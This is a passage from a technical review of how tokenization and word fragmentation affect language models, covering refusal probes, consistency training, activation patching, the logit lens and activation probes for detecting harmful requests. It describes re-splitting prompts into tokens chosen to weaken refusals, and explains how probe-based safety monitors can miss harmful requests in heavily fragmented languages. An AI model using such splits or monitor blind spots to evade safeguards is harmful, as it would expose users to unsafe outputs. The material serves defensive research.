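Training on varied splits, which Ghosh and Jyothi call an effective remedy for sensitivity to tokenization, gave the best accuracy on every kind of split but hardly changed the penalty for an unusual one. The relative drop in accuracy with random splits was 8.5% before training and 8.6% afterwards, and with single characters it went from 16.0% to 15.5%.

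### Refusals under a different split

Splitting the same text into different tokens can also change whether a model refuses a harmful request. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob, 2026) studied this in English using two probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from hidden states. One probe distinguished harmful from harmless prompts, as a measure of the model's refusal signal, and the other identified which of six topics a harmful prompt was about.

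They trained both probes on canonically tokenized prompts in OLMo 2 7B, an open model, then applied them to harmful prompts split into tokens in other ways. The probes read the model's activations at a marker after the request, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

| Split of the harmful prompts | Recognized as harmful | Topic identified |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 100% | 76% |
| Random | 60% | 57% |
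| Chosen to weaken refusal | 32% | 59% |

Random splits weaken both the refusal signal and the topic signal. Splits chosen to weaken refusal reduce the refusal signal much further but leave the topic as readable as random splits do. The topic can still be read more accurately than by always guessing the most common one, which would be right 35% of the time, so the model still holds a good deal of information about the request. These results come from 63 prompts and one model.

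The part of the model that produces refusals still works. When Wolf and colleagues added a refusal direction to the hidden states, the model refused 79% of the requests it had complied with. A random direction of the same length produced no refusals. Ivanova's results in Bashkir and Tajik look similar, though a lack of training text may be the cause there.

To restore the signal, Wolf and colleagues used consistency training, which teaches a model to behave the same way however a prompt is split:

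1. An unchanged copy of the model receives a prompt with its canonical split.
2. The copy in training receives the same prompt with a random split.
3. Training penalizes differences between the two, either in the tokens they predict or in their hidden states.

The method needs no new labels because it uses the model's own behaviour on canonical prompts as the target. With the version that compares predicted tokens, the share of harmful requests that led to an unsafe response under a chosen split fell from 40% to 2%. The original refusal probe, without retraining, classified 92% of the re-split requests as harmful.

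The training prompts have to include harmful ones. With harmless prompts alone, the rate of unsafe responses fell only to 31.5%, even though training removed about three quarters of the difference between the final hidden states of re-split and canonical harmful prompts. Similar hidden states therefore don't guarantee a refusal. By analogy, training a model on additional ordinary Khmer text could bring its Khmer hidden states closer to its English ones without making it refuse more often, but nobody has tested this.

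Consistency training also lowered scores on ordinary benchmarks, especially in the smaller models. These are the changes, in percentage points, for the version that compares predicted tokens:

| Model | General knowledge | Maths | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −2.4 | −7.5 | −21.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −10.4 | −9.2 | −22.7 |

Llama's refusal rate on harmless requests that superficially resemble unsafe ones also rose from 6% to 19%, while OLMo's stayed close to 7%. Comparing hidden states at the end of the prompt and throughout the answer reduced accuracy less in the two smaller models, but Gemma still lost 13.7 points on following instructions.

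### Why only the prompt should be re-split

Wolf and colleagues prove that randomly re-splitting only the prompt into tokens doesn't change what the best possible model would learn. The random choice of split doesn't depend on the response, and joining the tokens recovers the prompt's text. The tokens therefore contain exactly as much information about the response as the text does.

The average loss on the response tokens can then be written as a sum:

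average loss = *H*(*X* | *Z*) + *D* + *E*

*H*(*X* | *Z*) is the uncertainty about the response that remains once the prompt is known, which exists because most prompts have several good responses. *D* measures how far the model's predictions are from the true probabilities of those responses. *E* is the penalty for giving probability to non-canonical tokenizations of them.

Neither *D* nor *E* can be negative. Both are zero if the model always writes canonical tokens and gives every response its true probability however the prompt is split. The lowest possible loss is therefore *H*(*X* | *Z*), the same as in ordinary training on canonical prompts.

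Re-splitting the response raises the minimum possible loss. Suppose the next word is *time* and all eight splits are equally likely. Even if a model predicts the word with certainty, the random choice of split adds log 8, or about 2.08, to the loss. The loss is then lowest when the model reproduces the random splits. In the models that Wolf and colleagues trained with the most re-splitting of prompts and responses, 42% to 92% of output tokens were non-canonical. When they re-split only the prompts, the rate was below 0.1%.

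The proof covers the best possible model given unlimited data, so it doesn't contradict the benchmark losses. It implies that these losses come from the limits of real training and that a model could treat all splits alike without them.

### Unfamiliar splits and normal fragmentation

As with the artificially split English words described earlier, a re-splitting test in English measures the combined effect of more tokens and an unfamiliar split. Only the higher token count applies to Odia, because many models normally split Odia text into many small pieces.

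The results for the nine excluded languages suggest that splitting text into single characters does much more harm to a model that doesn't normally receive text that way. Qwen3 normally receives these languages almost as single characters. Gemma 3 normally receives longer tokens, and it scores higher than Qwen3 on canonical text in all seven languages in the table. When Gemma receives single characters instead, it scores lower than Qwen3 does on its own canonical text, again in all seven. In Bengali, for example, Gemma falls to 47.0%, while Qwen3 scores 57.7% with nearly the same split. The models differ in other ways too, so what each one normally receives may not explain the whole gap.

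*TokSuite* (2025) compares models that differ in their tokenizers, and its results are consistent with the findings above. The model most robust to small changes in its input had one of the smallest vocabularies, with 32,000 tokens learned only from English text. Such a tokenizer would split text in most other languages into small pieces, so the model may have become robust by training on them. The model was also less accurate on unchanged text.

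English tests may therefore overstate the harm from natural fragmentation, but they could also understate it, since models are far better at English than at Odia. They can't measure how many refusals a model loses in Odia.

### Refusals with matched tokenizers

A direct test would train two models on the same text and safety examples, but with tokenizers that fragment Odia to different degrees. Each model would learn Odia as its own tokenizer normally splits it, and researchers could compare how often the models refuse. Researchers could also add Odia tokens to an existing model (vocabulary expansion) and compare it with a copy that gets the same extra training without the new tokens. A brief literature search found no study that measures refusals using either method.

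Meister and colleagues have matched models for the first kind of comparison, but they measured how well the models predict text and perform on language tasks, not whether they refuse. Omitting a language from the tokenizer's training sample raised the prediction error in all 31 languages, most of all in Chinese and Korean. The choice of tokenizer therefore matters even when every model is trained with its own tokenizer. Differences between languages account for 99.4% of the variation in error, but this doesn't mean the tokenizer is unimportant, because the researchers measured error per byte, and scripts with more bytes per character can have lower error for the same content.

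The closest study to the second kind is Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues' *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (2024). They further trained chat models on ordinary text in Amharic, Bengali, Burmese, Gujarati, Sinhala, Tamil and Telugu, with and without 10,000 new tokens for each language. One of their safety scores measures how likely a model is to produce a benign sentence rather than a harmful one. For Qwen2.5 7B, this score averaged 9% before the extra training, 14% after it, and 20% when the new tokens were also added. The version with new tokens scored higher in all seven languages.

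That fits the idea that less fragmentation improves safety, but it has two other possible explanations. Both versions trained on 500 million tokens, but the new tokens are longer, so the version that used them trained on more text. As in the sycophancy study, splitting the sentences differently could also change the score itself.

The truthfulness results are less consistent. Qwen's average rose from 36% to 53% with extra training, and to 56% with both extra training and new tokens, but Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 36% to 22% with the new tokens. Without the new tokens, Llama's scores ranged from 0% in Amharic and Tamil to 94% in Sinhala, so the test seems too unstable to show what effect they had.

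## Comparing token positions across languages

Matched models could show whether fragmentation reduces refusals in Odia, but not where inside the model this happens. To find out, researchers would compare the model's hidden states on an Odia request with those on its English translation. Most methods for doing this match the two texts by token position, but the texts rarely have the same number of tokens.

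### Activation patching

Comparing two hidden states shows how they differ, but not whether the difference affects the output. Activation patching tests this by copying a hidden state from one run of the model into another:

1. Run the model on a source prompt, such as "The capital of Japan is", and save its hidden states.
2. Run it on a target prompt, such as "The capital of France is".
3. During the second run, replace the hidden state at one position and layer with a saved one, and let the remaining layers continue from there.
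4. Measure how the output changes.

If the model now answers "Tokyo", the copied state contained the information that the country was Japan. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, write the replacement in a form equivalent to this:

*h*(*T*, *i*, *j*) ← *h*(*S*, *i′*, *j*)

Here *S* is the source prompt, *T* is the target prompt, *j* is the layer, and *i* and *i′* are positions. The formula allows any pair of positions, so the researcher has to choose one. In the example the choice is easy, because both prompts have five tokens and the country is the fourth in each.

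### Estimating the effect of one connection

A hidden state combines the output of many components. A circuit is the small part of the model's computation that accounts for a behaviour. To find one, researchers treat the model as a graph whose nodes are components such as feed-forward layers and attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention step). An edge connects two components if one uses the other's output.

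The effect of an edge *e* is the change in some score *M* when that edge alone carries its value from a second, altered prompt:

effect(*e*) = *M*(*x* with *e* patched) − *M*(*x*)

*M* is usually the model's score for the right next token minus its score for a wrong one. Measuring every effect directly takes a separate run per edge, and even GPT-2 Small has on the order of 10,000 edges, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, point out. Edge attribution patching estimates all of them from one run on each prompt and one backward pass, which calculates how sensitive *M* is to each component's input. For an edge from component *u* to component *v*, the estimate is:

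*g*(*e*) ≈ (*z\*ᵤ* − *zᵤ*) · ∇ᵥ*M*(*x*)

*zᵤ* is the output of *u* on the original prompt, *z\*ᵤ* is its output on the altered prompt, and ∇ᵥ*M*(*x*) is the sensitivity of *M* to the input of *v*. If the output of *u* changes from (1, 2) to (3, 1), the difference is (2, −1). With a sensitivity of (0.5, −1), the estimate is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−1) = 2, so patching this edge should raise *M* by about 2.

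The estimate assumes that *M* changes in a straight line. If *M* is flat around the original prompt, the estimate will be too small even for an important edge. A common variant corrects for this by averaging the sensitivity at several points between the two prompts.

### When position *k* means something else

Both methods assume that position *k* plays the same role in the two prompts. Zhang and colleagues state that, for edge attribution, the altered prompt must keep the original's form, length and tokenization. Otherwise, the subtraction compares a component's output at one word with its output at an unrelated word.

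Suppose a tokenizer has a single token for "Nepali" in Latin letters, but its pre-tokenization pattern splits नेपाली at every vowel sign. The two prompts below differ only in the spelling of the subject.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin subject | Nepali | is | spoken | in | | | | | |
| Devanagari subject | na | -e | pa | -ā | la | -ī | is | spoken | in |

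Every word after the subject shifts by five positions. At position 4, the model is about to name a country in the first prompt, but in the second it has just read a vowel sign in the middle of the subject. Copying the hidden state at position 4 from the first prompt to the second would insert a state from the end of the sentence partway through a word. Researchers could learn little from the resulting output about how the model represents Nepali.

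Counting from the end would match "is", "spoken" and "in" correctly, but not the subject. The single English state for the subject could correspond to the sixth fragment, the only one with access to the whole word, or to all six together. Counting from the end would also fail with a full translation, because Nepali normally puts the verb last and the same distance from the end often falls on a word with a different role.

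Tokenization can also spoil an experiment within English. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) used a task in which the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. GPT-2 Small scored 100% and Llama 3 8B scored 0%. Llama's tokenizer splits a four-digit year after the third digit, so the model has presumably not seen one two-digit token follow another. The researchers left Llama out of this task, and for a task about professions they used only single-token professions. In a script that the tokenizer splits almost into single characters, a restriction to single-token words would leave hardly any to test.

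*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) matches token positions between two models with different tokenizers. Its method goes through both lists of tokens, widening a window in each until the windows contain the same text, and keeps only the hidden state at the last token of each window. If one tokenizer has a token for "1989" and the other splits it into digits, the method pairs the state at "1989" with the state at the final "9". It succeeded more than 99% of the time on 1,000 texts.

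Success means only that the characters matched. The researchers hope that the last state represents the whole window, but they do not establish this. The method also requires both models to read the same string, so it cannot match a Khmer sentence with its English translation.

### Adding up the positions

Many automatic methods for finding circuits avoid the choice of position. They add up an edge's scores over all positions, then include the edge everywhere or nowhere. Haklay and colleagues describe two ways in which this can produce the wrong ranking. These invented scores show both:

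| Edge | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | −9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | +6 | 0 | 6 |
| C | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | 8 |

Edge A has the largest effect at any single position but comes last because its effects cancel when summed. Edge C comes first only because it has a small effect at every position. Fragmentation could widen C's lead. If the same content took 24 positions instead of four and C still contributed 2 at each, its sum would rise to 48, while B's might stay at 6. A circuit found in Khmer could then differ from the English one only because the Khmer text has more tokens.

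Haklay and colleagues measured the size of the problem in GPT-2 Small with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary. They ranked the edges once by the usual sum over positions and once by a sum of absolute values, in which positive and negative scores can't cancel. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% in a control that applied the same ranking method to different subsets of the data. A similar comparison for the second problem gave 17.5%, against 3.6% in the control.

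These percentages show that the ranking depends on how researchers combine positions, but not which ranking is better. To compare the rankings, Haklay and colleagues tested whether a circuit still gave the full model's answer after they disabled every edge outside it.

Their own method treats the same edge at different positions as separate edges. The formula above covers only connections within one position, so they needed another estimate for attention edges, which connect different positions. For each pair of positions, they replace one query, key or value vector with its counterpart from the altered prompt and recalculate the head's output. They multiply the change in that output by *M*'s sensitivity to it. On the year task, the resulting circuits matched the full model about as often as ordinary circuits did, with orders of magnitude fewer edges.

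Treating positions separately makes the graph much larger, with about 590,000 edges for GPT-2 Small on the drink prompts. The number of attention edges, like the number of attention scores, grows roughly with the square of the prompt's length, so heavily fragmented text produces the largest graphs.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) still makes one decision per edge for all positions and leaves position-aware discovery to future work. As a check, the paper also calculates separate scores for each position. It finds 64% to 74% of the total at the position where the model makes its prediction. The rest is spread over the earlier text, which is where fragmented words would be.

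Zhang and colleagues calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights for several paraphrases, then look for directions that the paraphrases share. This method doesn't need paired prompts. The weights are the same whatever the prompt's length, so the paraphrases can differ in length. In principle so can translations, but all twelve of their tasks are in English. The gradient for each weight is a sum over all token positions, so effects at different positions can cancel here too.

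### Grouping tokens into spans

Researchers need to average position-aware scores over many examples, which is difficult because position 2 might be the whole subject in one example and half of it in the next. Haklay and colleagues solve this with a schema that divides every example into spans with the same roles in the same order. "War" and "Black Plague" can then both be the subject, even though they differ in length.

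The score of an edge *e* between two spans is then:

*g*ₛ(*e*) = (1/|*D*|) × Σ₍ₓ in D₎ Σ₍e′ in fₓ(e)₎ *g*ₓ(*e′*)

*D* is the set of examples. For each example *x*, *f*ₓ(*e*) is the set of token-level edges that connect the same two components as *e*, from any token in one span to any token in the other. The method sums the scores of those edges and averages the sums over the examples. For an attention edge from a subject to a one-token verb, the inner sum has one term if the subject is one token long and six terms if it is six tokens long.

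Haklay and colleagues tested schemas on three tasks using GPT-2 Small and Llama 3 8B, but did not run every task on both models. Circuits found with schemas matched the full model's behavior at much smaller sizes than circuits that ignored positions. Schemas written by another language model worked about as well as those written by people when that language model was also given information about which tokens mattered most to the model under study.

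All of these tests were in English. In a heavily fragmented script, the inner sum could bring back both problems the method was meant to remove. Six effects of 0.5 inside one word would add up to 3 and outrank a single effect of 2, while effects of +4 and −4 on neighbouring fragments would cancel out. A one-token English subject has only one effect to sum, so an English circuit and a Khmer circuit could differ because of span length alone.

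One of the English results supports this concern. On the year task, a schema that put all four digits of the starting year in one span produced less faithful small circuits than schemas that separated the first two digits from the last two, though it did better at larger sizes. As a precaution, researchers could give the last fragment of each word its own span, or report the largest effect within a span alongside the sum.

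Schemas also require a fixed word order. Haklay and colleagues had to analyse "When Mary and John went" separately from prompts that name the two people in the opposite order. English and Hindi could not share a detailed schema for most sentences, because Hindi normally puts the verb after the object.

### Where multilingual studies patch

Researchers who compare languages mostly choose a token position whose role is clear in every language, and the easiest is the end of the prompt. Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Can you map it to English?*, turned their tasks into multiple-choice questions with the same Latin answer letters in every language. They selected questions that Llama 3.1 8B answers correctly in English but wrongly in another language. Then they copied the hidden state at the last or second-last position from the English run into the other language's run, one layer at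 a time.

A copied state might contain only the answer letter, so the researchers repeated the test with states from unrelated English questions that had the same correct letter. Of 148 reading-comprehension questions that the model got wrong in Italian, 68.9% became correct when they patched in the state from the matching English question at layer 14, at the second-last position. For 41.2% of the 148, only the matching question's state worked. The answer letter could explain the other 27.7%. The researchers found the same pattern in the other languages they tested, including Hindi and Thai. The model answered 55.4% of the reading questions correctly in each of those two languages, compared with 80.3% in English.

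This supports the idea that many failures come from a middle-layer representation that differs from the English one. But by the end of the prompt, the model has read the passage, the question and the options, so a patch there replaces the result of all that reading. It can't show whether a Thai answer went wrong because the model failed to rebuild one fragmented word or because it misunderstood the whole passage. Patches in late layers are even less informative. In the last layer, patching the last position corrects nearly every answer simply because the model calculates its output from that state.

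#### The last token of a word

Dumas and colleagues studied individual words in Llama 2 7B. One prompt asks the model to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and another asks it to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the hidden states at the last token of the German word to the last token of the French word, from a chosen layer onwards. When they started at any layer from 0 to 15, the model tended to produce the Chinese word for "book". The copied states therefore carried the word's meaning without forcing the answer into Italian.

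They then averaged the states for the same word across five input languages. If each language had a separate representation, the average should be a useless mixture, but it made the correct translation more likely. The result was the same in several other models, though all the words were simple and easy to picture.

*When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 26 stages in the training of EuroLLM 1.7B, using 256 pairs of nouns. Shared representations appeared early in training, but how well a language used them depended on its share of the training data. Some apparent improvements were only changes in behaviour. For example, patching shifted the model's answer for the French word *avocat*, which can mean "lawyer" or "avocado", from "avocado" to the expected "attorney". Even without patching, the model largely failed to translate words into or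 out of Swahili and Welsh, which were not in its training data.

Patching a word's last token is reasonable because the model gathers the word's meaning there. But when a language's words are split into many tokens, a patch can fail for at least two reasons. The model may never have assembled the word, or some of the information may remain at earlier tokens. Thai and Khmer also have no spaces between words, so one token may contain the end of one word and the start of the next, which can make it unclear which token is a word's last.

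Scoring the answer raises a similar problem. Dumas and colleagues add up the probabilities of the first tokens of all correct translations, such as *nu* for *nuage* ("cloud"). Körner and colleagues score the whole word, because a wrong word can begin with the right token, as *organizer* might for *organ*. Scoring the first token could fail completely for Khmer, because every Khmer letter begins with the byte E1. If the tokenizer falls back to single bytes, all Khmer words have the same first token.

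*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) uses prompts about countries and their capitals in six languages, including Japanese and Chinese. It locates the last token of the country's name separately in each language. It uses this position because a patch at the end of the prompt in a single layer proved too narrow, as the copied information had no chance to spread. A weak effect at one position is therefore poor evidence that a model represents something differently in two languages.

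#### A fixed token in the prompt

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, also patched the end of the prompt, but designed their controls to separate the content of a model's output from its language. Their translation prompts end with the name of the target language and a colon, and their reading prompts end with "Answer:". They chose sentences that Gemma 3 4B translates well in one direction and badly in another, then copied the final state from the good run into the bad one. As controls, they copied the state from a different sentence or an average over many sentences.

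When the good run translated into English, patching layer 16 switched most outputs to English, regardless of which sentence the state came from. The sentence's content began to matter at layer 17. On reading questions, accuracy with the matching state was 22% when patching layer 16 and 71% when patching layer 17, while the controls stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing. Switches to languages other than English mostly began around layers 22 to 24. Two other models showed the same order at different depths.

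The languages include Khmer and Kashmiri, which makes this study more relevant to fragmentation than most. After patching, up to 44% of the outputs that should have been in Khmer were in Chinese. Kashmiri was an exception to the usual pattern as a target language. All the copied states switched the output at layer 17, so the test could not separate language from content. Qian and Scherrer attribute this to the model's Kashmiri being so poor that almost any foreign state could override it.

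They also patched the source sentence, but only between prompts that contained the same sentence, and found no effect. This is unsurprising, because the copied states should have been nearly identical to the ones they replaced. An informative test would copy states from a Hindi sentence into its Kashmiri translation, which would have required the researchers to match token positions between the two.

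Sentence-level translation has the same problem in the output, because the answer has many tokens. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) give the model part of the correct translation and compare its predictions under a normal prompt and an altered one. They measure the effect of each attention head at the position where the predictions differ most. Across 20 translation directions, including Swahili and Wolof, fewer than 1% of the heads had a large effect. But the position they measure at may play a different role in each language. For instance, if the altered prompt makes the target language unclear, the largest difference in Khmer could be at a byte that only identifies the script.

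#### Groups of tokens within one language

In *Lost in Reordering*, Nhayakkat, Verma and colleagues (2026) patched the body of the text, which they could do because each comparison stayed within one language. They rearranged groups of words in Hindi and Malayalam maths problems without changing the meaning, which lowered the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B from 76.3% to 61.8% in Hindi and from 76.9% to 61.9% in Malayalam. Both versions of a problem contained the same words, so the researchers could match words instead of position numbers.

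The experiment used 65 Hindi and 67 Malayalam problems that the model solved only in the original order. Tokens were sorted into nine categories, such as numbers, verbs and subjects, and each category's hidden states were copied from the original version into the rearranged one. Copying the states for phrases that link a thing to its quantity restored the right answer most often. The effect per token was strongest in the middle layers, roughly 5 to 25. Much of the damage from rearranging therefore seems to come from the model failing to match numbers to the things they describe.

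The study measures efficiency by dividing the number of restored answers by the number of tokens patched, so the result depends on fragmentation. If 20 answers recover after patching 200 tokens, the efficiency is 0.10. If the same words took 600 tokens and the same 20 answers recovered, it would be 0.03. The measure is useful for comparing layers within a category, but not for comparing Hindi with Malayalam unless the words take similar numbers of tokens. Patching a whole category also doesn't show which fragments of a word carried the information.

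### The parts of a text that nobody patches

| Study | Where it patches | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Ravisankar and colleagues | Last two positions | Passage, question and answer options |
| Dumas and colleagues; Körner and colleagues | Last token of a word | The word's earlier fragments and the rest of the prompt |
| Qian and Scherrer | Fixed token at the end | Source text in a different language |
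| Nhayakkat and colleagues | All tokens of one category | Individual fragments, and any comparison with English |

These designs can support claims about what a model does after it has read a text. A wrong answer in Hindi or Thai can become right when the model receives the English state, so the later layers can use that state in a Hindi or Thai prompt. The last step towards the answer is therefore probably not the main problem. Similarly, in Ivanova's experiment, adding the English refusal direction made the model refuse more often in Bashkir and Tajik.

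The comparisons between languages can't show that fragmentation caused a failure, because none of them copies states into the first or middle fragments of a word, where the effects of tokenization begin. Scarce training data or a poor translation could produce the same wrong state at the end of the prompt. The comparisons also work best where the model is already fairly competent, as the results for Kashmiri and Swahili show.

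Comparing layers across languages needs the same caution, because patching layer *j* into layer *j* assumes that the model has reached the same stage in both languages, just as patching position *k* into position *k* assumes that the tokens play the same role. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) compares models whose tokenizers have the same vocabulary size but cover between two and 419 languages. When the tokenizer covered fewer languages, translations had much more similar hidden states in the early and middle layers. If a patch starts to work at layer 14 in Italian and layer 18 in Thai, the tokenizer may therefore account for part of the delay.

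Combining patching with re-splitting would avoid most of these problems. Researchers could re-split a Hindi request into smaller tokens, then use the text-matching method to pair the word-end positions in the two versions. Copying states from the normal run into the re-split run, one word at a time, would show which words caused a lost refusal and by which layer the model needed their normal states. Busigin and Pinter have done much of this for single English words. The earlier caution about unfamiliar splits would still apply.

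## Reading hidden states in fragmented text

The logit lens and probes are common methods for reading a model's hidden states, whereas patching changes those states to see what happens to the output. The logit lens converts a hidden state into a list of likely tokens, and a probe converts it into a score for a property such as harmfulness. Fragmentation affects both methods, even though neither requires matching positions between two texts.

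### What the logit lens can name

A model normally converts only its final hidden state into next-token probabilities. The logit lens applies the same step to a hidden state **h** from an earlier layer:

*P*(*t*) = exp(**u**ₜ · **h**) / Σᵥ exp(**u**ᵥ · **h**)

Here **u**ₜ is the output vector of the vocabulary entry *t*, and the sum covers every entry *v*. For Llama 2, the lens always produces 32,000 probabilities that add up to one, so it can only describe a hidden state in terms of those 32,000 entries.

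If a word has no vocabulary entry of its own, the lens can show at most its first fragment before the model begins writing the word. The other fragments can appear only as the model writes it. In Khmer, the first fragment can be the byte E1, which also begins Burmese, Georgian and Amharic letters, so even a perfect reading would not identify the script. An English translation such as *flower* could appear in full.

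A hidden state may also hold a word in a form that only the later layers turn into tokens. A variant called the tuned lens is meant to correct for this. It uses a learned adjustment for each layer to make early readings match the model's final prediction. This adjustment could turn an English reading into a Chinese one, so the tuned lens is unsuitable for testing whether a model passes through another language before reaching its final prediction.

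### Whether models "think in English"

Much of the evidence for this popular claim comes from Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?* They gave Llama 2 prompts that called for a particular Chinese word. One prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by *fleur* ("flower"). They applied the lens to the last token of the prompt at each layer. In the first half of the layers, neither *flower* nor its Chinese equivalent had a noticeable probability. The probability of the English word then rose sharply around the middle, and that of the Chinese word overtook it near the end.

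The main test used 139 Chinese words, each with a single token in Llama 2's vocabulary and a single-token English translation. The lens could therefore have produced either word, so a lack of Chinese tokens can't explain why English appeared first. A more likely reason is that about 90% of Llama 2's training text was English.

The same selection would leave few or no words in a script that the tokenizer splits almost into single characters. Researchers could instead accept a word's first fragment, as Wendler and colleagues did for French, German and Russian. But in Khmer they might then compare the probability of *flower* with that of a byte that begins every Khmer word. English could appear first even if the middle layers were no closer to English than to Khmer. We therefore can't infer from the Chinese result what happens in such scripts, and the lens is a poor way to find out.

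Wendler and colleagues propose that the model's middle layers represent concepts in a space that lies closer to English words than to Chinese ones. They do not conclude that the model first translates the text into English, even for Chinese.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, make the stronger claim that models choose words in a space centred on English. They checked whether the English equivalent of each generated word appeared in the lens readings. When the models generated Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared for 41% of words in Aya 23 35B, a model trained on 23 languages, and for 71% in Gemma 2 27B. Nouns and verbs appeared in English more often than grammatical words did.

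Researchers have also tested the influence of English by changing a model's hidden states. They computed a vector for a topic, such as animals, from sentences in one language, then added it to the hidden states while the model generated text in another. English vectors generally worked better than vectors from the output language. This is causal evidence that representations derived from English influence word choice, but it doesn't imply that the model produces an English word as an intermediate step. The model may simply form a cleaner representation of a topic from the language it handles best.

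Other models give different readings. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) found that when Aya 23 8B translated from English to Chinese, several languages appeared in its later layers, including Japanese, although English was still the strongest. In Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, Chinese was dominant in most layers during the same task. Its developers had added about 20,000 tokens to Llama 2's vocabulary and trained the model further on Chinese. The training may have changed how the model works, and the new tokens changed what the lens could output, so the comparison cannot separate these two effects.

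The lens also can't always distinguish Japanese from Chinese, because a token for a character they share could belong to either language. Jinnai (2026), in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, trained a model to reason in Japanese and used the lens to see how early it departed from English, but could report only whether the readings were English or non-English. The two languages are easy to tell apart in the finished text because hiragana, one of the Japanese scripts, doesn't occur in Chinese. Jinnai calls the lens results suggestive rather than causal. The same ambiguity may affect the Japanese readings from Aya, although that study's word lists were designed to limit shared tokens.

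Harrasse and colleagues provide causal evidence about the later layers. They changed a small set of features there to suppress one output language and substitute another. This result and the shared features that formed in their model without any English training suggest that a common middle stage need not be English. But an English-leaning stage seems likely in models trained mostly on English, at least when they write Chinese or a major European language.

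### Romanized words in the middle layers

For some languages, the lens shows words from the target language in Latin letters instead of their usual script. In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 2 7B to translate the French word for "door" into Hindi. Pieces of the word in Latin letters appeared between layers 20 and 29, before the model produced *darwaza* in Devanagari. The researchers measured how often this happened in several models and seven languages, including Tamil, Georgian and Chinese. They counted a case if a piece of the romanized word had a probability above 0.1 in one of the last ten layers.

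The count could include only pieces in the model's vocabulary, which favours Latin script. If the model represented the sound of *darwaza* without any script, the nearest vocabulary entries might still be Latin pieces such as *aza*, because the Devanagari entries are mostly single characters. The reading would then look the same as if the model were spelling the word in Latin letters. The counting rule is also loose in the middle of a word, where any substring of the romanized form can count as a match. Applying the same rule to an unrelated word would show how many matches occur by chance.

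Saji and colleagues also used patching and found that models encode a word's meaning similarly whether the input is in its native script or in Latin letters. This supports the idea that the two scripts share a concept, but it doesn't test whether the model needs the romanized form to write Devanagari. A direct test would be to remove the romanized pieces from the middle layers and check whether the Devanagari output gets worse.

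*The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) extended the lens analysis to transliteration, which changes a word's script but not its language. When models rewrote Malayalam words in Devanagari, Arabic, Telugu, Cyrillic or Greek, romanized pieces again appeared in the upper layers. The researchers illustrated this with Llama 2 13B because its tokenizer has single tokens for Devanagari characters. They explain that newer tokenizers such as Llama 3's split the characters into bytes, which makes the lens output hard to read. Llama 3 may go through similar stages even though the lens would show them less clearly.

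Their interventions are more informative. They looked for attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B that influence script, then copied the outputs of five of them from a run on Hindi in Devanagari into a run on Hindi in Latin letters. Copying at every generated token made the model switch to Devanagari on all 70 prompts. Copying only at the first token switched 36% of them, and copying five random heads switched none. This result is measured by the script of the generated text, so it does not depend on what the lens can decode.

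The effect was weaker in the other direction, at 77% with copying at every token. Disabling the ten most influential heads made 20% of the Devanagari outputs switch to Latin letters, while no Latin outputs switched to Devanagari. This fits the researchers' view that Latin script is a kind of default, though most Devanagari outputs didn't switch. The experiment shows only that late heads control the script, not that the model romanizes each word first.

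### Reading a probe from one token or many

A linear probe gives each token a score by multiplying its hidden state by a learned set of weights, **w**. Researchers then need one score for the whole text, whose hidden states are **h**₁ to **h**ₙ. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* lists several ways to get one, including these:

| Method | Score for the text |
|---|---|
| Last token | **w** · **h**ₙ |
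| Average | (**w** · **h**₁ + … + **w** · **h**ₙ) / *n* |
| Maximum | the largest of **w** · **h**₁, …, **w** · **h**ₙ |

Suppose an English request has ten tokens. One of them, a dangerous word, scores 5 and the rest score 0, so the average is 0.5. In another language, the same request takes 50 tokens, and the dangerous word takes five of them. If all five fragments score 5, the average is still 0.5. But if only the last fragment scores 5, because the model hasn't processed the whole word until then, the average falls to 0.1. A threshold based on English averages would then miss the request.

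The maximum stays at 5 in both cases, but false alarms become more likely. If each token in a harmless text has a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, the chance that at least one does is 9.6% for 10 tokens and 39.5% for 50. Scores at neighbouring tokens are correlated, so the real increase would probably be smaller.

The score at the last token doesn't depend directly on the number of tokens, but that one hidden state has to summarize 50 positions instead of 10. If the last token is part of a Khmer letter, its hidden state may also mostly encode information about completing the letter. Reading the hidden state at a marker that the chat format adds after the request avoids this second problem.

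Google DeepMind had similar difficulties with long English inputs when it trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). Probes trained on short inputs often failed on long ones. Averaging diluted the signal when only a small part of the input was harmful, while a weighted average with learned weights raised too many false alarms. These inputs were long because they contained more text, so the results may not apply directly to a short request that takes many tokens.

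One proposed solution takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens. Ten tokens cover several English words, but Llama 3's tokenizer needs 8.5 times as many tokens for Khmer as for the same content in English, so ten Khmer tokens hold only about as much as one English token.

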